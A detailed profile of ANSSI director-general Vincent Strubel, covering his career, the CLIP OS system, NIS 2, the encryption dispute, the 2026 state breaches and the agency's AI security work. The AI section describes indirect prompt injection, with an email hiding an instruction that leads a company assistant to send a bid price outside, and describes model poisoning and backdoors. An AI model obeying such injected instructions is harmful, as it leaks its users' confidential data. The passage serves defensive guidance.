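# Vincent Strubel, director-general of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI

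## The agency, and Strubel's career up to 2022

Vincent Strubel is a French state engineer who has led the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI), France's national cybersecurity agency, since January 2023. He also spent most of his earlier career there, first as a specialist in operating system security and later as a manager. Ministers, deputies and companies listen to him mainly because of his position. ANSSI writes the security requirements that French ministries have to meet, and its teams step in after serious attacks, so the threats Strubel describes are usually ones his own staff have handled. Some of what he tells parliament about how France organises cyber defence is also a defence of ANSSI.

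### What ANSSI does

A decree of 7 July 2009 created the agency as a *service à compétence nationale*, a central-government service whose remit covers the whole country. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which assists the Prime Minister on defence and security (ANSSI, 2023). The agency is therefore outside the ministries of the interior and the armed forces, and it works for all ministries. Strubel has called it the conductor of the state's cybersecurity chain.

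Strubel described the agency's daily work to deputies at a hearing on 13 May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2026). ANSSI receives about ten reports a day, and about four turn out to be real incidents that need closer attention. Some of these need little work or go to private firms under ANSSI's supervision. Others need far more, and the largest response took 2,500 person-days, or roughly twenty people working full time for six months. The agency has about 660 staff.

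The rest of the agency's effort goes to prevention. ANSSI can carry out about fifty security audits a year. France has around 300 operators of vital importance, the companies and public bodies whose failure would endanger the functioning of the country, and together they and the state have thousands of computer systems to check. The agency therefore ranks the systems, with nuclear deterrence, the diplomatic and classified networks and the military functions first, then critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, then everything else. Since 2014 ANSSI has also approved private auditors, who can do the same kind of work on more systems than its own staff could reach.

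Much of this activity concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Outsiders who find such flaws send ANSSI several hundred reports a year, some of them anonymous. Strubel told the deputies that flaws were harder to correct, or patch, than to find, because an organisation needs good control of its own systems to correct them, and the French state runs thousands of applications built on very different technical choices.

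### Defence kept apart from attack

ANSSI does not spy or carry out cyberattacks. In *CLIP OS*, a talk for Linux kernel developers, its engineers Ravier and Salaün (2018) introduced their employer with the line "We are not an intelligence agency". The DGSE handles foreign intelligence, the DGSI handles domestic intelligence, and Comcyber, a command in the Ministry of the Armed Forces, handles military cyber operations. These three share expertise and compare analyses with ANSSI, the defence procurement agency and the foreign ministry in a coordination body called C4, under the authority of the SGDSN.

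At the May 2026 hearing, the deputy Patricia Lemoine asked Strubel whether France should change this doctrine, which she described as defensive, with a declared restraint on offensive means. She contrasted it with the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which had chosen to develop offensive capabilities. Strubel replied that France does have offensive capabilities, but that by design they have never belonged to ANSSI. The arrangement keeps roles distinct and preserves trust, and in his view the French model has succeeded partly because ANSSI is not an intelligence service. He added that retaliation could not be the whole answer to cyberattacks, because an attacker can rebuild servers more easily than a victim can repair the damage to a hospital or a sewage works.

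The argument from trust is the stronger of the two, though Strubel didn't explain how it works. A company that calls ANSSI after a break-in has to open its networks to the agency, and a researcher who reports an unknown flaw hands over something an intelligence service would like to keep. An agency with no offensive mission has no use for that flaw except to get it fixed. The point about hospitals and sewage works is a good reason not to rely on hitting back, but it doesn't show that defenders and attackers must work in separate organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, which gives its defenders ready access to intelligence. France has to get the same benefit through coordination, which is the purpose of C4. Strubel didn't compare the results of the two models, and it would be hard to do so since, as he told the same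 hearing, nobody can count cyberattacks in a way that allows countries to be compared.

### Training and first posts

Strubel entered the École Polytechnique, an engineering school overseen by the Ministry of the Armed Forces, in the class of 2000, and also graduated from the telecommunications engineering school Télécom ParisTech. He is an *ingénieur général des Mines*, the highest rank in the Corps des Mines. A corps is a body of French civil servants who are recruited in the same way, share a legal status and a ladder of ranks, and remain members as they move between posts. The Corps des Mines, named after the mines its engineers once inspected, now supplies technically trained officials to senior posts across the state. In ANSSI's organisation chart of November 2025, the heads of Expertise, of Strategy and of the oversight unit also came from this corps.

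Strubel began his career in 2005 at the DCSSI, the central directorate for information systems security, which became ANSSI in 2009. The chronology that ANSSI (2023) published on his appointment lists him there as an expert in operating-system security. An operating system shares out a computer's memory, storage and devices among programs, so a specialist in its security works on what one program can do to another. In 2009 he took charge of the laboratory for hardware and software architectures. He became head of the scientific and technical division in 2012 and of the whole Expertise sub-directorate, one of the main departments under the agency's executive office, in 2014. He held that post for six years under Guillaume Poupard, whom he later succeeded as director-general.

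The chronology gives Strubel's titles and dates but almost no detail about what he did in each post. His own account of the skills the field needs helps a little. Speaking to students at his old school in January 2024, he distinguished highly specialised experts from generalists who work partly in technology and can translate technical facts into law, economics and industrial policy. He had held both kinds of job by then. École Polytechnique's *Cybersecurity needs explode as cyberthreats grow* (2024) also quotes him as saying that France would never meet the challenge "if it remains a challenge for technicians".

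### CLIP, an operating system with two compartments

The best-documented technical project linked to Strubel is CLIP, later CLIP OS, a hardened operating system built on Linux. ANSSI (2018) says development began in 2005, the year he arrived as an operating-system specialist. He presented it in June 2015 at SSTIC, a French security conference held in Rennes, in a talk billed as a pragmatic approach to designing a secure operating system. *SSTIC 2015 Compte-rendu* (Lopes, 2015) lists him as the sole speaker. ANSSI credits the system to its teams, and the talk does not show how much of it he designed.

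CLIP lets officials work on sensitive documents and use the public internet on one laptop, in two isolated environments. The safe alternative is to issue two computers, but people on the move don't want to carry both. According to ANSSI's *CLIP OS*, the isolation is meant to keep sensitive information from leaking onto the public network. The intended users were the French administration and operators of vital importance. *SSTIC 2015* (2015), a write-up by Intrinsec, the security firm where Lopes worked, notes that the system was not meant for the public.

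When a CLIP OS machine starts, it first loads a trusted part called the Core, which then opens the compartments in which people work. *Architecture*, the documentation of the later version 5, calls these compartments Cages. Each Cage holds the applications and documents of one confidentiality level and usually appears as a separate desktop session. Cages can communicate with each other only through a service in the Core, and they can reach the Core only through services that are themselves confined and have few rights.

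Ravier, Godinho and Sautereau (2019), in *CLIP OS*, describe further restrictions inside the system. An ordinary Linux machine has an all-powerful "root" account. On CLIP, nobody can log in as root, and administration, audit and updating are divided among roles with limited rights. The administrator cannot read other users' data, a feature that mrybczyn (2018), in *Compartmentalized computing with CLIP OS*, picked out as typical of the system's aims. The system also refuses to run programs from any location where users can save files. In version 4, the system files became writable briefly during start-up so that updates could be installed, and were then locked again. The updates were digitally signed and arrived through an encrypted connection.

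An attacker who exploits a flaw in the web browser on the public side controls the browser, but has no direct route to the Cage with the sensitive documents. A malicious program saved in the user's folder will not run from there, and there is no root login to steal. Engineers call this approach defence in depth. The designers assume that some attack will succeed before a patch arrives, and try to limit what the attacker gains. Strubel applied the same idea to the whole state at the hearing in May 2026. He said that correcting every flaw at once was an illusion, and that organisations needed architectures that could tolerate vulnerabilities for a time.

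CLIP's design has one weak point, because all its compartments share a single Linux kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. An attacker who compromises the kernel may also break the separation between them. Qubes OS, a better-known system begun five years after CLIP, runs its compartments as virtual machines, each with its own kernel. *Sécurisation du poste de travail multi-environnements (non classifiés)* (2026), ANSSI's guide for makers of multi-environment computers, now also assumes virtual machines for the user's environments, on the ground that they separate more strongly and completely than kernel mechanisms alone. It adds that separate physical computers still give the best guarantees.

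According to the same guide, version 4 of CLIP had official approval to handle unprotected and "restricted" information side by side. Restricted is a marking below the classified levels of Secret and Top Secret. ANSSI released the source code in September 2018, while Strubel headed Expertise, and invited outside developers to contribute to version 5. That version still had no graphical interface in June 2019, and the agency no longer maintains either version. CLIP remained a small product, but the administration used it for years, and ANSSI learned from it what to expect of other developers' products. The list of security functions in the 2026 guide comes from the work on both versions.

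### OSIIC, 2020 to 2022

In July 2020 Strubel left ANSSI to direct OSIIC, the new operator of classified interministerial information systems, and Renaud Labelle, his deputy since 2018, took over Expertise. The SGDSN formed OSIIC by merging the government transmissions centre with ANSSI's digital sub-directorate. Like ANSSI, OSIIC is a service of the SGDSN. It runs the state's secure communications. Le Quotidien du Médecin put its staff at 300, including civilians and military personnel.

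This was the first organisation Strubel ran. He came from ANSSI, which mostly sets requirements, checks systems and helps victims. As head of an operator, he had to keep a service working every day for users who would complain if security got in their way. He also had to merge two groups of staff, one of them from ANSSI, into a single organisation.

There is little evidence of how well he did the job. In announcing his return, ANSSI said he distinguished himself at OSIIC during the Covid-19 pandemic by proposing innovative solutions for the state's essential services. It did not name the solutions or the services that used them, and the praise comes from a press release welcoming him as the agency's new head. The SGDSN and the government were probably satisfied with him, since the Prime Minister proposed him for the larger post, but little more can be concluded.

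English-language accounts sometimes confuse the dates of this period. Martin correctly writes in *France announces Vincent Strubel as new top cybersecurity official* that Strubel joined in 2005, but a later sentence could be read to mean that he joined ANSSI in July 2020, when he in fact left it for OSIIC. The "fifteen years at ANSSI" that both Martin and the agency mention run from 2005 to 2020 and include his four years at the DCSSI. He then spent two and a half years at OSIIC, until the Council of Ministers named him director-general of ANSSI on 4 January 2023.

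## Leading ANSSI since January 2023

Strubel took up his post on 5 January 2023, the day after his appointment. He succeeded Guillaume Poupard, who had led ANSSI for nine years, most of its existence, and had left in December 2022. Poupard's deputy, Emmanuel Naëgelen, stayed on. In ANSSI's statement on the appointment, Strubel credited Poupard with opening the agency up and making France a major player in cybersecurity, and he announced no change of direction.

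### Counting attacks at the Paris Olympics

The 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games were Strubel's first big public test as head of ANSSI. By his account, many analysts had predicted a catastrophe and doubted that France could secure the event. ANSSI counted about 500 cyberattacks on the Games, while the International Olympic Committee counted 55 billion. Strubel explained the difference to deputies at a hearing on 13 May 2026, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel* (2026).

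ANSSI counts one attack for each combination of a target, an attacker and an effect that the attacker sought and obtained, while other organisations count the messages an attacker sends. The counts differ most when an attacker tries to knock a website offline by flooding it with requests, because a single operation can involve millions or even billions of messages. If an attacker took down a ticketing site by sending it two billion requests in one afternoon, ANSSI would record one attack and an organisation that counts messages would record two billion. Counted by message, 28 such afternoons would exceed the Olympic Committee's total.

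Strubel used the example to answer the deputy Josy Poueyto, who had described France as one of the most attacked countries in the world. She cited a trade-press figure of 54,000 security incidents in the first quarter of 2026. ANSSI's figure for all of 2025 was 1,366. Strubel replied that nobody knows whether France is attacked more than other countries, because there is no common unit and no reliable count. Nobody knows what share of attacks fail either, though he said most do on the systems ANSSI monitors.

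He is right about rankings, which are also unreliable because a country that watches more of its networks will find more attacks. A high count may therefore be a sign of good detection. But the same caution applies to his own figures. He told the deputies that the threat had reached a high plateau and was not exploding, since ANSSI had handled about 1,360 incidents in each of 2024 and 2025. He admitted that these data have selection biases. The mix of incidents also changed while the total stayed flat. Data thefts rose by about 50 percent between the two years, while ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, declined slightly. Criminals also claim thefts that never happened. Strubel said that 60 percent of claims in 2025 were bluffs, and that disproving a false claim takes as much effort as analysing a real theft.

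No cyberattack disrupted the competitions, which is better evidence of how well France defended the Games than the figure of 500. Strubel told the deputies about one failed attempt, in which pro-Russian activists targeted sewage works in the hope of polluting the Seine and tried to make the public believe they had succeeded.

### From a few hundred operators to thousands

Unlike the Games, the government's main planning scenario, set out in the national strategic review of July 2025, has no fixed dates or known list of organisations to protect. In that scenario, foreign state services attack critical infrastructure while criminals paralyse hospitals and local authorities, and looser groups add enough noise to overwhelm responders. Strubel cited Poland, which reported a coordinated attack on its power network on 29 December 2025 and attributed it to Russia. The attackers targeted a thermal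 power station and about thirty points where renewable energy joins the grid. He told the deputies that the state could not cope alone with a crisis on this scale.

One of the agency's responses was REMPAR25, an exercise in September 2025 in which nearly 1,300 public and private organisations of all sizes rehearsed a cyber crisis at the same time. Strubel said he knew of no precedent for it and called its effect remarkable, but he gave no measurements. Such an exercise teaches managers whom to call and what to shut down first, but it doesn't repair their systems.

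NIS 2 is meant to make them do the repairs. Until now, about 500 French organisations have had reinforced cybersecurity duties. Strubel expects the directive to put about 20,000 under supervision, while LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026) gives a range of 15,000 to 18,000 and RTL's *15.000 entreprises concernées, débats sur le chiffrement* (2026) more than 18,000. The French bill generally covers groupings of municipalities and only the largest individual towns, so that small municipalities can share the effort. It covers subcontractors directly only if they are digital suppliers, but organisations will have to keep a map of the digital subcontractors they use. Strubel told deputies in July 2025 that ANSSI's responders often meet attackers who understand a victim's systems better than the victim does, because the victim has no such map.

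ANSSI can currently refer an organisation that ignores the rules to a judge for criminal penalties. Under the bill, an independent commission could impose administrative sanctions, which Strubel expects to be faster and more effective. Loupia (2026) reports in *Projet de loi NIS 2* that ANSSI could also announce an attack on a hospital or telecoms operator, or order the organisation to tell its users.

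These powers could weaken the trust that Strubel gives as a reason for keeping ANSSI out of intelligence work. A company may hesitate to call the agency for help after a break-in if ANSSI can later start sanction proceedings or publicise the incident. The separate commission reduces this problem because ANSSI's staff would not decide the penalty, but they could still supply the evidence.

A bigger difficulty is the number of organisations. At fifty audits a year, ANSSI would need 400 years to examine one system at each of 20,000 organisations. It has about 660 staff, roughly one for every thirty organisations, and many of them do other work. ANSSI will therefore depend on others. The bill allows it to use approved outside auditors, and regional and sectoral response centres (CSIRTs) handle incidents that don't need the national agency. According to La Lettre's *Les nouvelles courroies de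 transmission cyber dans l'industrie à l'initiative de l'Anssi* (2026), four more centres are planned under ANSSI's aegis for the car industry, chemicals, renewable energy and alternative telecoms operators, aimed particularly at subcontractors in those industries.

Smaller victims can use 17Cyber, an online service run by a public-interest group that Strubel chairs. It directs them to the police or to one of about 1,200 listed private firms, and the regional centres are due to join it. Strubel compared it to the French ambulance service, which may send a vehicle or tell the caller to see a local doctor.

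At the July hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel* (2025), Strubel said that ANSSI would have to wait at least three years after the legal framework was settled before demanding full compliance. The agency had already discussed the rules with more than seventy trade federations. He worried about setting requirements so high that organisations gave up, or so low that they spent money without becoming safer. He also wanted to keep technical requirements out of the law itself so that ANSSI could correct the mistakes it expected to find in its first version.

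Much of ANSSI's work is elementary. At the 2026 hearing, Strubel described small hydroelectric plants that anyone could reach from the internet, protected by a factory password such as 1-1-1-1. The deputy Antoine Valentin cited ANSSI's finding that, at the end of 2025, more than 6,200 exposed systems still had flaws made public in 2023 or 2024, and asked whether the agency needed stronger powers. Strubel said it should first apply the laws already adopted or on their way, including the Cyber Resilience Act, a European regulation that will stop manufacturers selling connected equipment with default passwords. His answer was reasonable, but it depended on parliament, and France was already a year and a half late with NIS 2.

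The European deadline was 17 October 2024. The special committee delivered its report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale* (Bothorel, Bouloux and colleagues, 2025), to the Assemblée on 10 September 2025, but the full chamber took up the bill only on 9 November 2026. Deputies passed it at first reading on 17 November by 464 votes to 64. Deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text before it could become law, and there were no reports of a final vote by early December. The European Commission has meanwhile taken France to the EU's Court of Justice over the delay.

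### Police access to encrypted messages

Part of the delay came from a dispute over encryption. Services such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. The company running the service therefore can't give the police a readable copy.

Article 8 ter of a drug trafficking bill debated in early 2025 would have required messaging services to give the intelligence services access. Bruno Retailleau, then interior minister, was its most prominent defender. He and other supporters argued that traffickers had moved from telephone calls, which the authorities can tap, to applications that they can't. They said the article would only restore a power the state already had over telephones, with official authorisation and for named suspects. They denied that it amounted to a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that lets an outsider in. One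 method they had in mind was a "ghost participant", which would leave the encryption itself intact. The company would silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation, and the suspect's phone would encrypt each message for the investigator too.

This method requires the company to be able to add a reader without the users noticing. An intruder in the company's systems could use that ability, and so could another government, under its own laws and against its own suspects. Legal safeguards can limit what French investigators do, but not what a foreign intelligence service does. Supporters of the method are convincing about what the police have lost, but less convincing about how to restore it without exposing everyone else who uses the same application, including ministers and company directors.

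Senators responded to article 8 ter by adding article 16 bis to the cybersecurity bill, to bar the state from imposing backdoors on encrypted messaging services. Parliament later dropped 8 ter. When deputies asked Strubel about the ban in July 2025, he said that as ANSSI's representative he could hardly oppose it, but that it was perhaps unnecessary now that 8 ter was gone. He called encryption a complex problem with no fully satisfactory option, and said experts needed time to assess the options before parliament had to choose. He held the same position a year later, in an interview that Clubic's *Chiffrement vs Police* (2026) headlined with his remark that the choice would be political.

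Strubel answers to the Prime Minister, so he had good reason to leave the decision to elected politicians, but his argument for dropping the ban was weak. A ban of this kind is mainly useful against future proposals, and the supporters of police access had not given up. A better practical argument, which he didn't make in that answer, was that the article could delay a law ANSSI badly needed. That is more or less what happened when the Assemblée postponed the bill again on 6 October 2026. Boero (2026), in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France !*, attributed the delay to the disagreement over encryption as well as a crowded agenda.

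*Loi Résilience* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that deputies deleted article 16 bis on 10 November by 69 votes to 37, with one abstention. The deletion removed a barrier to a later law that might give the police new access to messages, but did not itself grant that access. Senators could still ask to restore the article in the negotiations over the common text.

### The breaches and disputes of 2026

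In April 2026 attackers broke into a portal of ANTS, the agency that issues French identity documents, and accessed personal data. On 30 April the Prime Minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced measures to protect the state's systems, including a new authority for digital technology and AI, later named Ariane. Some observers took the announcement as a rebuke to ANSSI. On 13 May, the morning of Strubel's hearing, a press article reported serious tension between the agency and the Prime Minister. Its unnamed sources complained that ANSSI was no longer fulfilling its missions and had become too administrative.

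Strubel flatly denied any such tension. If it existed, he said, the state would soon replace the director-general, and as far as he knew nobody planned to. He added that attacks on the agency hurt staff who gave up evenings, weekends and holidays to deal with incidents. He said Ariane, the new authority, would manage the state's digital systems and strengthen the work of Dinum, the government's central digital directorate, while ANSSI would go on setting security requirements and checking that they were met. The chair of the hearing, Sabine Thillaye, had described Ariane differently, as a body that would impose security rules on all the ministries. If her description was accurate, the responsibilities of Ariane and ANSSI would overlap more than Strubel suggested.

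The deputies also raised more specific criticisms. Thierry Sother asked about the rarity of ANSSI's inspections and how many were unannounced. Strubel said there were fifty audits a year but didn't say how many were unannounced. Patricia Lemoine said that a security expert claimed to have reported two critical flaws to ANTS well before the attack, one of which was still open a week after it. She asked whether ANSSI could make sure that state bodies fixed such flaws by a deadline. Strubel repeated that flaws are harder to fix than to find, but he didn't say what had happened to the expert's reports or give a deadline.

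Strubel defended ANSSI's work on ANTS by pointing to its priorities. ANSSI had audited and secured ANTS's most sensitive system, the TES file, which holds biometric data, and the France Identité application had been certified at the highest European level. The portal that the attackers entered was less critical. This is a fair account of how an agency that can do so few audits has to behave, but putting national security first has limits. Strubel himself said that thefts of personal data, however serious, are not strictly a matter of national security, and the safety of the biometric file is little comfort to people whose details have been stolen.

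The agency's defenders blame the ministries. INCYBER NEWS's *Cybersécurité de l'État* (2026), a June opinion piece, objected that critics had made ANSSI an ideal culprit after the ANTS breach and called for holding decision-makers responsible instead. On this view, ministries receive sound advice and neglect it because a minister or director who postpones security work seldom faces consequences. Strubel was more diplomatic, but his list of unfinished work in the ministries supports the same view. They still had to deploy two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and deal with obsolete systems. Both are long-standing, well-known recommendations. ANSSI can fairly be blamed for not knowing the state of a portal it never checked, but it doesn't run the ministries' computers or control their budgets.

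Massive cyberattacks hit the tax administration over the summer. Other public bodies attacked in recent months include the employment service France Travail, the national register of bank accounts and the ministries of housing and education. According to Belfiore's *REACTIV* (2026), the Prime Minister asked ANSSI in September to set up a reinforced response capacity of that name for attacks and data leaks in the administration. The request came with a faster timetable for the ministries' security work and deadlines running to 2030. LeMagIT's *Une véritable autorité de l’Anssi en cas de cyberattaque* (2026) stressed that the agency would have more authority when attackers hit a ministry. A Prime Minister who had lost confidence in ANSSI would probably not have given it this larger role. That supports Strubel's claim that the reform was not aimed at his agency, though it doesn't prove there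 was no tension in May.

In mid-September attackers stole the contact details of 22 million people from a subsidiary of La Poste. Data also leaked from ANSSI itself, through a flaw in Metabase, a program for querying databases and charting the results. Rahmoune (2026) reported in *Personne n'est à l'abri !* on 1 October that the same flaw had affected Dinum. The leak embarrassed ANSSI and makes it harder to argue that ministries would be safe if they followed the agency's advice. It fits better with Strubel's view that systems have to tolerate some open flaws.

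On 19 November Lecornu presented a wider plan. According to Boero (2026), in *Après le piratage du fisc et des frigos*, each ministry will have to set aside a minimum budget for cybersecurity from 2027. This addresses the complaint by ANSSI's defenders that ministries cut security first. On 3 December, La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported that the government was creating few new posts despite the plan. Strubel was almost certainly still director-general at the start of December 2026, since La Lettre filed that article under his name and there were no reports of a successor.

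## How AI security entered ANSSI's work

ANSSI began working on artificial intelligence before Strubel became its director-general. According to the agency's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, the work started in 2017 with research on detection and widened in scope in 2022. Strubel was head of Expertise when the research started and was running OSIIC when it expanded. As director-general, he is responsible for everything the agency has published on AI since 2023, though its guides and assessments appear under ANSSI's name rather than his. The activity report names Hugo Mania as head of the AI project. In his editorial for the same report, Strubel wrote about technological upheavals but did not mention AI by name.

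ANSSI's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* divides AI security into three parts. AI systems need protection, because attackers can break into them as they can into any other software. Defenders can use AI, for instance to detect signs of an intrusion. Attackers can also use it to automate their attacks or tailor them to each victim. The agency gives priority to protecting AI systems, so most of its AI publications tell organisations how to install and run them safely.

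### The 2024 guide and the company assistant

In November 2023, Strubel's first year in charge, ANSSI co-signed British guidelines on developing AI securely. ANSSI published its own guide, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, in French on 29 April 2024 and in English that September. It contains 35 recommendations for organisations that use large language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code. It leaves out ethics, privacy and the quality of the models' answers, which ANSSI considers outside its remit or expertise.

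ANSSI sorts the threats into three types. In a manipulation attack, someone sends malicious requests to a working system to make it misbehave. In an infection attack, someone tampers with the model earlier, by altering its training data or hiding a backdoor in it. In an exfiltration attack, someone steals information from the system, such as its training data, its users' questions or the model's parameters.

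An engineering company might have an assistant that answers staff questions about contracts, technical reports and personnel files. For each question, the system searches a database of company documents and sends the most relevant passages to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages.

The company must first decide which documents to use for training and which to keep in the database. Access permissions cannot be attached to what a neural network has learned. If the company trains the model on payroll files, anyone who can question the model may be able to extract a salary from it. ANSSI therefore recommends training a model only on data that its users are entitled to see. Other documents can stay in the database, where the system can check the employee's rights before passing anything to the model. An engineer who asks about a colleague's pay then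 gets nothing from the payroll file, because the model never receives it.

If the assistant can also read and send email, an attacker can email the company a message with a hidden instruction to find the price of the next bid and send it to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model receives both the employee's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and may carry out the attacker's instruction. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the company's network.

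ANSSI recommends limiting or forbidding automatic actions when the system handles outside material, and requiring a person to approve any critical action. Filters should screen inputs for malicious requests and outputs for sensitive details, such as project references. The assistant should run in its own part of the network. The company should log both the employee's question and the text the system sent to the model, so that investigators can later find the email that caused the trouble. It should review the assistant's access rights regularly, for example every month, because a software update can change them.

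Some of these measures are stronger than others. A filter that looks for a project's name may miss a paraphrase, and human approval does little good if employees click "yes" without reading. Access rights and a ban on sending mail still work when an attacker has manipulated the model. This is the same defence in depth as in CLIP. But an assistant that can't act alone saves its users less time.

The guide also covers staff who use public services on their own initiative. ANSSI tells organisations never to put sensitive data into tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepL. It also strongly advises against using AI to write whole blocks of code for encryption or managing access rights.

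### The Paris summit paper and the crisis exercise

ANSSI's next major AI document was an international paper, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*. The agency presented it on 7 February 2025 at a scientific event during the AI Action Summit in Paris. ANSSI's English web page wrongly dates it 7 February 2024, but the agency's catalogue gives 7 February 2025, and every page of the paper bears the date February 2025.

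Nineteen foreign agencies from eighteen countries co-signed the paper. They came from Canada, India, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and twelve EU countries: Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands (two agencies), Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. No American or Chinese agency signed. Five French public bodies also took part, including the data-protection authority CNIL and the computer-science institute Inria.

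The signatories set out five main risks:

- Attackers compromise the servers or administration tools on which the AI system runs.
- They get in through a supplier, for example by tampering with an open-source library.
- They use the AI system's connections to reach other systems, including industrial equipment that acts on the physical world.
- Staff rely too much on AI, use unapproved tools, or lose the ability to do the work when the system fails.
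- Attackers corrupt training data so that the system later gives wrong answers.

The advice starts from how an organisation intends to use an AI system. The organisation should give the system less autonomy where an error would do more harm, and require human approval where necessary. It should also map the suppliers of its models, software and data, and keep only the connections the system needs. The signatories asked governments to fund research, develop security certification and bring cybersecurity agencies together with AI safety institutes. These recommendations are sensible and rather general, as one would expect of a text that twenty agencies had to accept.

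ANSSI was more specific in its press release *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), which ranks the threats. Conventional methods, such as hijacking an administrator's account, remained the most credible way to attack an AI system. The agency gave the example of a warehouse whose cameras use AI to spot intruders. An attacker could poison the model so that it treated anyone in clothes of a certain colour as harmless, but ANSSI thought this would be particularly complex and need a lot of preparation. It was more worried about the aftermath of a suspected attack. Investigators may be unable to find out why a model went wrong, so an organisation has to be ready to manage without it for a long time.

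In the press release, Strubel said the summit had shown that AI and cybersecurity experts needed to work together better, away from "merchants of fear" and "merchants of dreams".

The agency tried to bring the two groups together on 11 February 2025 with a crisis exercise at the Campus Cyber, a centre near Paris that houses companies and public bodies in the field. According to *AI & Cyber* (2025), ANSSI's account of the day, 200 professionals of twenty nationalities attended, along with fifty facilitators and observers. Participants sat in mixed groups and discussed a crisis as the organisers revealed it in stages. In one scenario, opportunistic criminals exploited a critical flaw in an open-source model and stole data through an AI office assistant. In the other, a state attacker poisoned an airport's video-surveillance data.

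The most useful lesson is that a company can usually correct ordinary software with a patch, but retraining a model may cost too much. Participants suggested adjusting only some of the model's parameters or switching temporarily to another model. They also wanted security alerts that data scientists could understand, and manual procedures for critical work. Their proposal to record the model's written reasoning for investigators to study after an incident is weaker than it looks, because a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

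ANSSI published the account in September 2025, with a kit that other organisations can use to run the exercise. The recommendations summarise the discussion during the exercise, and nobody tested them on a live system. ANSSI notes that they bind neither the participants nor the organisers.

### INESIA, Germany and the G7

France also announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in early 2025. The SGDSN and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it jointly. INESIA brings together researchers and engineers from ANSSI, Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation. They work on systemic risks, the performance and reliability of models, and support for AI regulation. France joined the international network of AI safety institutes through INESIA.

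ANSSI is one of four contributors to the institute and does not run it. Its role under the European AI Act is also limited. In September 2025 the government left supervision to the authorities that already monitor each sector's products. ANSSI will advise them on cybersecurity, and PEReN will advise them on performance and robustness. ANSSI also helped Dinum deploy Albert, the administration's own generative AI tool.

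INESIA gained importance in 2026, when Anthropic gave only a small group of mostly American organisations access to its Mythos model. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a note by CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, called for a European network of model evaluators built around the institute. France would need people able to test such models and permission from the developers to do so.

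ANSSI has worked with Germany mostly on practical guidance. In 2024 it wrote a paper on AI coding assistants with its German counterpart, the BSI. Their next joint paper applied "zero trust" to language models. A zero-trust network checks every request, even from users and programs already inside it. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short web summary, lists restricted access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical ones among the main recommendations. The summary page is dated May 2026, but ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates the paper itself to 11 August 2025. Much of this advice was already in the 2024 guide, but a supplier working in both countries now gets it from both agencies.

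ANSSI took over the presidency of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group on 1 January 2026. In May the group published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials for AI, which is a list of the components in an AI system. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes entries for the model's lineage, the origin and sensitivity of its data, its software dependencies and its security controls. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular open-source model, a company with these lists can look up which of its products contain a descendant of that model instead of having to ask every supplier.

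The lists depend on what suppliers declare, and they won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has found. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) also states that the minimum elements are not mandatory. ANSSI co-published the document and held the presidency when it appeared, but ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) credits the Italian agency ACN and the BSI with negotiating it.

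### What attackers were doing with AI

On 4 February 2026, ANSSI's incident-response centre, CERT-FR, published *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, a twelve-page assessment of the threat in 2025. The paper describes how attackers used generative AI at several stages of an attack. Groups linked to Iran used Google's Gemini to research targets, and a group linked to China generated text for fraudulent emails. North Korean operators created false company and employee profiles, and criminals used AI to write malicious code. Ukraine's cyber defence department said that Russian operators had used it to search stolen data for valuable material.

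Google had found a new kind of malicious program, Promptflux, that uses Gemini to rewrite its entire source code every hour so that security software will not recognise it. ANSSI noted that such a program requires fairly sophisticated developers. It concluded that generative AI had become one more convenient tool for experienced groups, while beginners could use it to learn and to get answers to technical questions. Both could work faster and on a larger scale.

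The agency also said it knew of no AI-assisted cyberattack against a French target. It had not itself identified an AI system able to complete every stage of an attack alone. It said there was no proven case of attackers exploiting a previously unknown flaw that a generative model had discovered, and nobody had reported to ANSSI an incident in which attackers poisoned a generative model's training data.

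Almost all the evidence came from others, mainly Google, Microsoft and security companies. ANSSI's own evidence about attackers consisted of websites its investigators had come across several times, which looked legitimate, appeared to be made with generative AI, and delivered malware or collected technical details about visitors. This is hard to reconcile with the statement about French targets. The sites may have targeted people elsewhere, or ANSSI may not count a generated web page as an attack carried out with AI, but the agency didn't say which.

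ANSSI's failure to observe AI-assisted attacks is weak evidence that there were none, because responders see the email that reached the victim and the program that ran on the computer, but rarely see how the attacker wrote them. ANSSI acknowledged that it is difficult to judge attackers' progress from their interactions with targets.

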